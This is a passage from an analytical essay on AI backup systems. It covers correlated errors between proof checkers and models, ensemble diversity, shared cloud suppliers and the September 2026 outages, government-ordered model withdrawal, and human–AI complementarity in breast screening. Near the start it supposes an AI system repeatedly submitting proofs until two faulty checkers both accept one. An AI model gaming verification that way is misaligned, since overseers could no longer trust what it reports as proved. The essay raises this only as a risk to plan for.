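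Checkers can also contain faults. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, therefore encourages people to write separate versions of the checker's core, since disagreements between them can reveal faults. In July 2026, Lean's (2026) release notes described a fault that let the official version accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separately written version called nanoda did not have this fault but had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. A forum post, *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, quotes the project's account of how a bogus proof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, passed both the official version and a week-old copy of nanoda.

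An ordinary proof would almost never trigger unrelated faults in two checkers at once, but someone who knows about both faults can write a proof that does. Multiplying the checkers' failure rates therefore underestimates the risk from an attacker. It could also underestimate the risk from an AI system that keeps submitting proofs until both checkers accept one.

Formal checkers are probably the most dissimilar second channel available for software and mathematics. They cannot be used to read mammograms, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tumour looks like.

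### Training a system to find faults

The second system could also look for signs that the first reading is wrong, such as a suspicious area that the first system ignored, instead of reading the scan again. Training that rewards it for finding errors does not push it towards the first system's answer, but it will still overlook any kind of tumour that it did not learn to recognise from its training data.

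*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested arrangements in which one model audits what others propose. Using an auditor from a different model family did not reduce the errors shared with the judge that the arrangement would replace, although the researchers had expected it to. Pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one helped more. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge beat the judge's score by 10 points, while the one with the most overlap beat it by 3. With only six arrangements, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a buyer should not rely on the developer's name to predict whether two models will make different errors.

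### Rewarding difference during training

Developers can also reward difference directly. In 1999, Yong Liu and Xin Yao published negative correlation learning, which trains several models as a team. Suppose model i predicts a number fᵢ, the correct value is y, and the team's answer is the average prediction f̄. For each model, training minimises

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The first term is the model's own squared error. The second rewards the model for differing from the team's average, and λ sets the size of the reward. The method works because of an identity:

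(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The team's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the spread (variance) of their answers. Suppose a tumour is 10 mm wide. If two models both answer 12 mm, the average squared error is 4 and the spread is 0, so the team is off by 2 mm. If they answer 8 mm and 12 mm, the average squared error and the spread are both 4, so the team's answer, their average of 10 mm, is exactly right.

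This works better for a team of models than for a backup. With λ = 1, answers of 5 mm and 15 mm are as good as 8 mm and 12 mm, because both pairs average 10 mm. But if one model then goes offline, the other is off by 5 mm. A smaller λ reduces this problem but also the reward for being different.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) adapted the method to small language models. Yunis trained the models on simple stories and tested them on Wikipedia articles in simple English. Teams rewarded for differing had an average prediction error of 7.66 to 7.69, which was not significantly different from the 7.68 for teams whose members differed only in their random starting points. Giving extra weight to words that earlier models had predicted badly did not help significantly either.

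Yunis suggests that the method fails partly because it rewards models for disagreeing even when the others are right. Because a language model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible next words, it can also earn the reward through changes that don't matter. A related method, which rewards models for representing the data differently, raised image classifiers' accuracy on a new set of images from 29.8% to 35.7%. In language models, it changed the internal representations but left the predictions much the same.

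These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and Yunis trained them one after another, whereas the original method trains them together. Rewarding difference might work better in larger models, but no result here shows that it makes their errors overlap less.

### Choosing finished systems by their errors

Other researchers apply the same idea to models that already exist. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) collects the questions that each model in a team failed and scores how its failures correlate with those of the other models. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses this measure for models that handle both images and text. The most useful rule for a buyer is the title of a 2026 paper, *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*. When few cases have known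 answers, Tieman and Markou's comparison of how differently models write could help narrow the choice of models.

Choosing models that can correct each other's errors does not guarantee that combining them will help. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined all 31,900 possible groups of two to four models drawn from 30 language models. In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right. Yet a majority vote of three models beat the best of them in only about 10% of groups, or 19% when Kim used separate questions to identify the best member. Several common measures of difference also mainly reflected the models' accuracy.

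### When a weaker system is the better partner

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a buyer could choose models by accuracy alone if their errors were independent. When errors overlap, a less accurate model can be the better choice.

Suppose a screening service uses system A, which misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers. It can add system B, which is just as accurate but similar to A, or system C, which is weaker but more different. Both systems read every scan, and a referee decides when they disagree:

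| Per 1,000 cancers | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the second system on its own | 100 | 200 |
| Missed by both systems | 60 | 30 |
| Systems disagree | 80 | 240 |
| **Missed if the referee is always right** | 60 | 30 |
| **Missed if the referee is right 90% of the time** | 68 | 54 |
| **Missed if the referee is right 80% of the time** | 76 | 78 |
| **Missed if the referee picks at random** | 100 | 150 |

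C is wrong twice as often as B, but with a perfect referee it halves the number of missed cancers compared with B. It loses this advantage if the referee is right in less than about 81% of disagreements. C is also a worse replacement when A is out of service, but with a perfect referee, B is the better choice overall only if A is out more than 23% of the time.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a formula for how good the referee must be before a mixed team beats its best member:

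s* = (q − M) / (O − M)

Here q is the accuracy of the best member, M is the average accuracy of the team, and O is the team's accuracy with a perfect referee. A referee who picks at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For A and C, the threshold is (0.90 − 0.85) / (0.97 − 0.85), or about 0.42. With two systems, a referee meets this threshold by being right in about 71% of disagreements. A service whose referee falls below it would miss fewer cancers if it used A alone.

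Differences between AI systems are a problem for the proposal to let human skills go. A and C disagree on three times as many cancers as A and B do, and practised radiologists currently settle such disagreements. So the more a service relies on its AI systems being different, the more it needs people who can tell which one is right. A third AI could settle the disagreements instead, but it would have to be right about the scans on which the other two disagree.

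### Whether to mix language models

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several language models answer the same request, then had a model combine their answers. Their combination of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether this success came from mixing different models. They replaced the answers from six different models with six answers from the best one, and kept the same model to combine the answers. The score on AlpacaEval rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. The six models had scored between 25.4% and 53.1% on their own, so the mixture had included many poor answers.

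Li and colleagues then tried three models, one each specialising in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject's test, repeated answers from the specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. When they averaged scores across the three tests, two mixtures beat repeated answers from the best all-round model, but by no more than 0.35 percentage points. Greater variety improved results when the answers were equally accurate, but accuracy had a larger effect on all three tests.

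Maryanskyy and colleagues reply that both studies blended the answers, which can make the best one worse. In their own 42-task experiment, a mixed team had a win rate of 81% against a single model when a judge picked one answer, but only 18% when a model blended them. Independent judges found effects in the same direction, but 53–67% smaller. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also reports that mixed teams beat the best single model with the same number of agents on a logic test.

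Some favourable results do not address Li and colleagues' point. *PACE* (2026) notes that one study of debates between different models did not compare the debates with repeated answers from one model. There may also be easier ways to get variety. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), having one model answer several interpretations of a yes-or-no question often worked better than asking several models.

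Li and colleagues' result matters less for a backup than it first seems, because repeated answers from one model, like identical copies, cannot correct a mistake it always makes. Their experiments are a good reason not to blend a strong system's answers with a weak one's, but not a reason to do without a second system that flags possible errors.

### Who would pay for difference

A developer attracts customers by scoring well, and the safest way to do that is to use methods that already work. Difference is harder to sell because its value depends on which other systems the customer has. A system's errors may differ from one rival's but resemble another's. A developer that gives up shared data also bears the whole burden of doing so, while only customers who also pay for a competitor's system benefit.

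Customers could offer to pay for AI systems that catch what their current system misses. A screening service could test bidders' systems on a secret set of scans and rank them by how many of the cancers missed by its current system they find, at a fixed rate of false alarms. But if the current system misses one cancer in ten, the service needs 1,000 known cancers to get 100 misses. At the detection rates in the Spanish trial, that means roughly 140,000 to 160,000 exams, plus years of follow-up to find the cancers that everyone missed. Only a large or national programme is likely to have this much data.

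A public body can also more easily pay to train a system differently. A national health service could train one on old scans and the women's later diagnoses. A government that funds a national language model could choose different training text and forbid training on other models' answers.

Such a model could be useful even if it were weaker than the commercial ones, as system C is in the example. The difficulty is political, since a minister would have to defend spending public money on a system that ranks below its rivals. The quickest way to improve its ranking would be to copy those rivals, but the country would then have a separate supplier whose model shared many of their faults.

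### How far the second premise survives

The second premise is that any remaining overlap is small or removable. This is most plausible for software and mathematics, where a formal checker can reject most faulty work if people can write and check the specification.

For tasks like reading mammograms, engineers can remove particular faults that AI systems share, such as radiologists' labelling mistakes, but they currently have no general method for making joint failures rare. A second system that reads ultrasound images might help most, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different kinds of sensor does not make design faults independent. A screening service would still have to measure how often both systems miss the same cancer, and it would need someone who could settle their disagreements.

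## Shared suppliers, data centres and legal orders

The third premise of the argument for letting human skills lapse is that no single technical fault or legal order can stop every system. This premise can be false even for two mammography systems that almost never miss the same cancer.

### The chain behind a model

When a hospital uses an AI system over the internet, its request usually passes through a network company that filters and directs traffic. It then reaches a data centre, often owned by a cloud company, where the model runs on specialised chips that need constant power. A second model doesn't help if the fault is in a part of this chain that both models use.

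A few companies dominate most of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world's cloud market in 2025. Cloudflare, a network company, handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Data centres in the same area can also depend on the same power grid. In July 2024 a fault on one power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch from the grid to their own backup supplies at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

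If TSMC stopped making chips tomorrow, existing models would keep running on existing chips, and customers would notice the shortage over months. Network faults take effect within seconds. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration at an outside networking company kept many users from opening ChatGPT's website for about three hours (OpenAI, 2025). Cloudflare had a worldwide failure that morning, and news reports said it also disrupted Claude. But ChatGPT's phone apps kept working, as did OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to connect to its models. A hospital whose software used the API would have been unaffected, so a buyer has to trace how its own software connects to each model.

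The beta-factor model shows how much a shared supplier matters. Suppose two AI services are each unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a supplier they share, both are down together for about 4.6 hours a year.

AI developers reduce their own risk by renting computing capacity from many suppliers. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack, according to VKTR (2026), and OpenAI also rents from Microsoft and Amazon. Each developer is then less likely to lose all its capacity when one supplier fails, but rival developers have more suppliers in common. Customers benefit if rivals that share a cloud have enough spare capacity elsewhere to keep running when it fails. If neither rival has that capacity, the failure slows both.

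### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within a few hours. Grok's developer is SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The companies' incident records give these times, converted here to Pacific time:

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:07 am | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
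| ChatGPT | 7:43 am | 9:55 am | A "routing error" |

Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three were affected together for 93 minutes. The disruption was partial, though. Gizmodo quoted an Anthropic spokesperson calling Claude's problem a "partial outage". OpenAI applied a fix for the routing error at about 8:17 am and later recorded another period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). If ChatGPT worked normally between the fix and the later errors, the true overlap was shorter than 93 minutes, and perhaps not much longer than the first 34 minutes.

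Some reports added Google's Gemini to the list. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, says the companies confirmed all four disruptions. But Google had announced no outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's service history. An organisation with Gemini as its backup could probably have kept working.

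No one has confirmed a common cause for all three outages. An early theory was that one of Microsoft's cloud regions had failed, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such failure in Microsoft's records. Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages that day either. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

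### A shared site in Memphis

Claude and Grok have a known connection through SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts, at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. After the September outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Because Claude's trouble began within minutes of Grok's, many people concluded that Anthropic was one of them.

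If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok should not be running there. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk wrote that his company had already moved its training to another site, Colossus 2, before it agreed to the lease. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes SpaceX's trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. A fault confined to Colossus 1 would therefore probably have stopped Claude's work there without affecting Grok.

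However, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic has access to capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. A fault at Colossus II, or in power or network equipment serving both sites, could have affected both companies.

Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok. Anthropic could have moved its work from Memphis to other suppliers, or Claude could have had a separate fault. Anthropic had recorded errors in one model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 5:37 to 5:56 am, before Grok's outage began, which slightly favours a separate fault. A shared site is still the most plausible explanation for Claude and Grok failing so close together, but neither company has confirmed it, and nothing connects ChatGPT to Memphis.

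### Users moving to the next service

ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok, so some people suspected that users of those two had turned to it and overloaded it. In that case the outages would be linked even if the companies shared no suppliers.

Suppose three services of equal size each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and all its users switch to the other two, demand will be 120% of what those two can handle. In general, n equal services can absorb the loss of one only if each normally uses no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is two-thirds for three services. Chips are scarce and expensive, so a developer has good reason to run closer to full capacity than that.

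In a possible precedent from June 2024, ChatGPT was down for almost three hours one morning, and Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, had shorter problems during the same period, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity was over capacity, as we would expect if ChatGPT's users had moved there.

The cause of a Claude outage in early 2026 is less clear. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* links it to a surge of new users who were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the US military. But Improve the News (2026) attributes what seems to be the same outage to Amazon's cloud, after objects struck a data centre in the Middle East and started a fire.

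Overload from users switching services is a weak explanation for the ChatGPT outage on 3 September. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT at the peak, compared with about 2,600 for Claude and Grok combined. If complaints are roughly proportional to users, ChatGPT's load would have risen by less than 10% even if every Claude and Grok user had switched to it. Complaints are a crude measure of user numbers, because they also depend on how bad each outage is and who uses the service.

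OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's traffic to a small part of its capacity, and requests failed for about 40 minutes. This explanation does not rule out overload, since a routing error and an overload can occur together, and extra users would make such a fault worse. OpenAI also reported an incident in which cloud maintenance disabled one regional copy of a database and the remaining copies could not carry the full workload.

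### How likely a coincidence was

Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once, as Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted. To estimate how unusual, we can start from the companies' own figures. Notebookcheck reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. It gives no figure for Grok, so suppose 99.5%. If the three fail independently, the share of time that all are down together is

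0.0036 × 0.006 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0000001

That is about 3.4 seconds a year. At this rate, 93 minutes of joint downtime would take about 1,600 years to accumulate. The published figures include the September outage, so they slightly overstate the chance of a coincidence.

This seems to prove that the outages had a common cause, but the answer changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Joint downtime per year | Time to build up 93 minutes |
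|---|---|---|
| Outages are independent and equally likely at any hour | 3.4 seconds | 1,600 years |
| All outages occur within the same quarter of the week's hours | 54 seconds | 100 years |
| Each service has some kind of incident 5% of the time | 66 minutes | 17 months |

Outages probably cluster in working hours, when demand is highest and engineers make most of their changes. Like hard scans in the Eckhardt–Lee model, this clustering makes the services fail together more often, even though none affects another.

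The 5% assumption reflects how minor an incident can be. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, and many affected only some users or products. The availability percentages give partial problems less weight than complete failures, whereas the 93-minute figure counts every minute in which a service had any recorded problem. Since the September outages were more serious than most incidents, the right answer lies between the first and last rows.

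The calculation also changes if one fault in Memphis stopped both Grok and Claude, because the only coincidence left to explain is ChatGPT's failure the same morning. If OpenAI's incidents start at random times, the chance of at least one starting during Claude's 173-minute outage is about 7% at August's rate and 13% at July's. The chance of one as serious as this was lower, because most of those incidents were smaller. Even so, one shared fault and a coincidence explain the three outages better than a hidden cause behind all of them.

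Overlaps between two services are even easier to explain by chance. At the published rates, ChatGPT and Claude would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year if their failures were independent. LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported that the two also failed on the same day in April 2026.

Customers planning a backup have reason to distrust the multiplication behind the 1,600-year figure. A vendor could multiply the same three availability percentages and promise 3.4 seconds of joint downtime a year, but customers who relied on these three services lost much of a morning.

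### Withdrawal by government order

Engineers can usually end an outage within hours, but a government-ordered withdrawal can last much longer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the episode. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about 35 times the total downtime of Claude's website in the 90 days to early September.

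The order covered only two models, so customers could still switch to Anthropic's less advanced models, a rival's existing models or a model they had downloaded. But OpenAI initially limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the same government's request. Customers who wanted to replace Anthropic's best models with the newest rival might therefore have found that access to it was limited too.

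Legal orders are a common cause of failure that reliability models handle badly. The beta-factor model needs a record of past failures, and there are too few such orders to estimate a rate. Governments also choose which models to restrict. If officials worry about what the most capable models can do, they will restrict the best model and its closest competitors together. Customers would most naturally pair those models, but a weaker backup would be more likely to stay available.

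Export controls are unlikely to target a mammography system, but they could cut off a hospital's access to a general model it uses to write discharge letters or check prescriptions. If a hospital outside the United States buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all three suppliers are under the same foreign government. The hospital could add a developer based elsewhere, such as Cohere in Canada or Mistral in France, but it would still need to know whose data centres that developer uses.

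Suppliers can also withdraw capacity from AI developers. Either side can end SpaceX's leases to Anthropic with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, the first of which can end by early April 2027. Much of Anthropic's later capacity still depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals. SpaceX also sells Grok, which competes with Claude, so a customer who buys both for safety relies on SpaceX for all of Grok and part of Claude's computing capacity.

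Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. That should make the company less dependent on landlords, but it would still be subject to government orders.

### Using several providers

Subscribing to a second provider is the easiest remedy, and it works against most outages because most affect only one company. Choosing a provider that depends on different suppliers is harder. Notebookcheck warns that customers can rarely tell from outside which services share infrastructure. Gemini would have been a good backup for Claude on 3 September, but Google also supplies Anthropic. Claude and Gemini will have more infrastructure in common from 2027, when VKTR reports that a further five gigawatts of capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom will start to come online.

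Large customers could demand a list of the sites and suppliers behind each service, with notice of any changes. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot assess how likely overlapping failures are to recur without a clear account of them. A provider may refuse to publish the list for security or commercial reasons, but it could share it in confidence with a regulator or a large customer.

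Switching to the backup also needs practice. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new access or waiting for engineers. This would reveal a missing password or an incompatible data format, but not whether the backup has enough capacity on a day when thousands of other customers are also switching to it. A customer can reserve capacity by contract, but must then pay for computers that are idle most of the time, much as it would have to pay for spare radiologists.

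### Running a model on one's own computers

Open-weight models are a stronger remedy. An organisation can download one and run it on its own machines, so it keeps working when the internet, the cloud or the developer's service fails. The model still needs electricity and someone who can maintain it. Notebookcheck recommends local models as a fallback for ordinary users, though it acknowledges that they are not as good as the large cloud models. It mentions Muse Glimmer, a free model from Meta that runs on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

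The cost of running a system locally depends on the volume of work. The EDITH trial will screen an average of about 640 women a day. If a computer took one minute to read each exam, a single machine could handle the whole trial. Screening services could therefore easily afford to run a reading system locally, if the developer's licence allowed it. A bank with millions of customer conversations a day would need far more hardware, and most of it would sit idle until the cloud failed.

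A local model also offers some protection against withdrawal. The Commerce Department could remove Anthropic's models from use because they run on computers that Anthropic controls. Nobody can recall a local model's files from thousands of hospitals and firms in the same way. But a government can make using the model illegal, or refuse contracts to anyone who uses it.

Legal restrictions are a serious possibility for Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling American companies' growing use of these models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also warned that companies would need years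 to remove the models. Their recommendations are not law, but a US hospital or power company that keeps a Chinese model as its backup could lose permission to use it at short notice.

The report also calls for more American open models, which would give US organisations a safer choice. For organisations elsewhere, the sensible precaution is to keep downloaded models from more than one country and test them regularly. These measures don't help with silent failure, because a local model may have learned the same mistakes as the cloud model it replaces.

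### Exit plans in financial regulation

Financial regulators already have rules for dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For any technology service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must document and test the strategy, and identify another provider or a way to bring the work back in-house.

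DORA also addresses hidden overlap. Before signing a contract, a firm must consider whether it already depends on the same supplier or a closely connected one, and whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also weigh the risks of long chains of subcontractors. A bank that used Claude and Grok for the same critical function would therefore have good reason to ask whether both rely on the same data centre in Memphis.

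European authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could therefore directly examine the clouds on which many models run, but not the models' developers.

The UK has similar rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects them to have exit plans for important outsourced services, including one for a sudden exit if the supplier collapses. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Regulators can then require the supplier to test its resilience, report serious incidents and prepare for the end of its services. The banks and insurers that use it remain responsible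 for their own plans.

These rules are the best existing model for other industries, and a health service could adopt much of them. But an exit plan that takes six months to move a bank to a new supplier would have been too slow to help during the 19-day withdrawal in June, let alone on the morning of 3 September. The rules also let a firm choose between another provider and its own staff and systems, so a bank could meet its duty to plan an exit by naming a second AI company, even if none of its employees could still do the work.

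## Humans as a channel with different errors

The fourth premise of the argument for letting human skills lapse is that people would be no better as a backup than another AI. A second AI now makes fewer mistakes than a person on many tasks, but a person, like a weaker AI system, can still be the better backup if she catches more of the first system's mistakes. Whether she does depends on how much her mistakes differ from the first system's and how much less accurate she is than the second AI.

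### How much weaker the person can be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, calculated how large the accuracy gap between a person and an AI can be before combining their answers stops helping. In their experiment, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A program then combined the answers of two people, two networks or one of each, taking their confidence into account.

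Scores correlated less between a person and a network (about 0.4) than between two people (about 0.7) or two networks (0.65–0.75).

The researchers also derived a condition for a mixed pair to beat both two people and two machines. An organisation that already uses one AI only needs the comparison with two machines. If the person's and the machine's scores are equally noisy, the mixed pair is better when

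(dH² + dM² − 2ρ·dH·dM) / (1 − ρ²) > 2dM² / (1 + ρ′)

Here dH and dM are the skill of the person and of the machine. Skill is how far the right answer's average score is above the wrong answers' scores, relative to the noise. The correlation between person and machine is ρ, and the correlation between the two machines is ρ′.

Suppose two AI systems are each right 90% of the time on a question with two equally likely answers, and their scores have a correlation of 0.7. Together they are right 91.8% of the time. If a person who is right only 88% of the time replaces the second AI, and the person's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the first AI's, the pair is right 92.9% of the time. The person is a better partner than the second AI until the person's accuracy falls to about 84%.

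The bar rises as the AI improves:

| Accuracy of each AI alone | Accuracy of two AIs together | Accuracy above which a person is the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.8% | 84.3% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 99.2% |

In the last row, the person can make more than seven times as many errors as the AI and still be the better partner. But few people are right 99.2% of the time on difficult tasks.

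The correlation between the person's errors and the AI's matters just as much. If the errors were unrelated, the person would need only about 70% accuracy in the first row. If the correlation rose to 0.7, the same as between the two AIs, a person of roughly comparable skill would have to match the AI's 90%. Anything that makes people's errors more like the AI's therefore removes the reason to prefer a person to a second AI.

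Steyvers and colleagues checked their condition against 320 comparisons and found that mixed pairs did better only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. A person paired with AlexNet, a weak network, did not always beat two people.

### Whether people still make different mistakes

Evidence that people and machines make different errors goes back to the image networks of the 2010s. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Like CAPA, this measure corrects agreement for chance, but it counts only whether two decision makers are both right or both wrong on an image. Different networks' errors overlapped heavily, but their overlap with people's errors was little more than chance predicts.

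Those networks are now very old. Current models learn from far more images, and from text that people wrote, so their mistakes could now be more like ours. Language models share many errors with one another, so the question is whether they share as many with people.

The most direct test comes from medicine. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with those of five language models, across 2,133 written case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only language models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to systematic differences between human and machine errors, which let each side correct the other.

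This is good evidence against the fourth premise, because it compares adding a physician with adding another AI. But the models were much weaker than today's best. If a current model makes a fifth as many errors, many physicians may now fall below the threshold in the table, even if their mistakes differ from the model's as much as before. The physicians also read tidy summaries rather than examining patients, who can give a physician information that no summary contains.

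### The MASAI trial

In breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported reading worked. Software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were instructed to read the images before switching on the software's marks around suspicious spots.

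The final results, published in January 2026 by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, add the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
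| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly passed | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading, and screening found 29% more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial met its main goal of showing that AI support is no worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI support is better.

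MASAI mostly replaced the second radiologist with AI, and a person still read every exam. Its results fit the claim that a person and an AI make a better pair than two people, but they do not show whether that pair is better than two AIs.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes a little closer, because an AI and two radiologists each read the same exams without seeing the others' verdicts. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised the number of cancers found by about 6%. The trial did not include a second AI, which might have added more or less.

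Using AI to detect more cancers can also increase recalls. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study of 42,236 mammograms in which replacing the second radiologist with AI improved sensitivity by 8.4% but raised recalls from 1,244 to 2,112. MASAI avoided such an increase because its radiologists dismissed most of the software's warnings. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% of exams unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

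When the software in the MASAI trial failed on 342 exams, radiologists gave those exams ordinary double reading. This worked because practised readers were already there. The radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so about 64% of all readings in the trial were unaided. We cannot learn from MASAI how radiologists perform after years of reading only with AI, because its radiologists never stopped practising without it.

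### Why different errors are not enough

A person and an AI, like two AI systems, need someone to settle their disagreements well, and often that is the person herself. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person is wrong on 150, and both are wrong on only 30. They disagree on 190 cases. If the person makes the final decision, she has to settle more than 63% of those disagreements correctly to beat the AI alone. If she picks between the two answers at random, the pair makes 125 errors on average, 25 more than the AI alone.

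*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more promising on tasks where people already outperformed the AI. By contrast, in an example from *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), an AI that detected fake reviews was right 73% of the time, and giving people the final say made the results worse.

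These findings do not contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants worked alone and never judged the machine's answer. A program combined their answers with the machine's. On the most distorted images, the mixed pairs' accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.6% when the program ignored both sides' confidence and the kinds of mistake each tended to make. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) accordingly lists two conditions for a successful team: its members must make different errors and be more accurate when they are more confident.

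People who see the AI's answer may also overlook how much their own evidence overlaps with the AI's, a problem that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses. A radiologist who suspects that a shadow is harmless may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though both judgements rest on the same blurred patch of the image.

Vaccaro and colleagues' result is a serious objection to having a person approve every output of a more accurate AI. It is less relevant to backups, because it measures performance when the AI is working about as well as usual. If a new X-ray machine makes the software misread scans, the radiologist may become the more accurate of the two. Combinations tend to help when the person is more accurate, but the radiologist can help only if she notices that the software is misreading scans.

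### How people come to share the AI's errors

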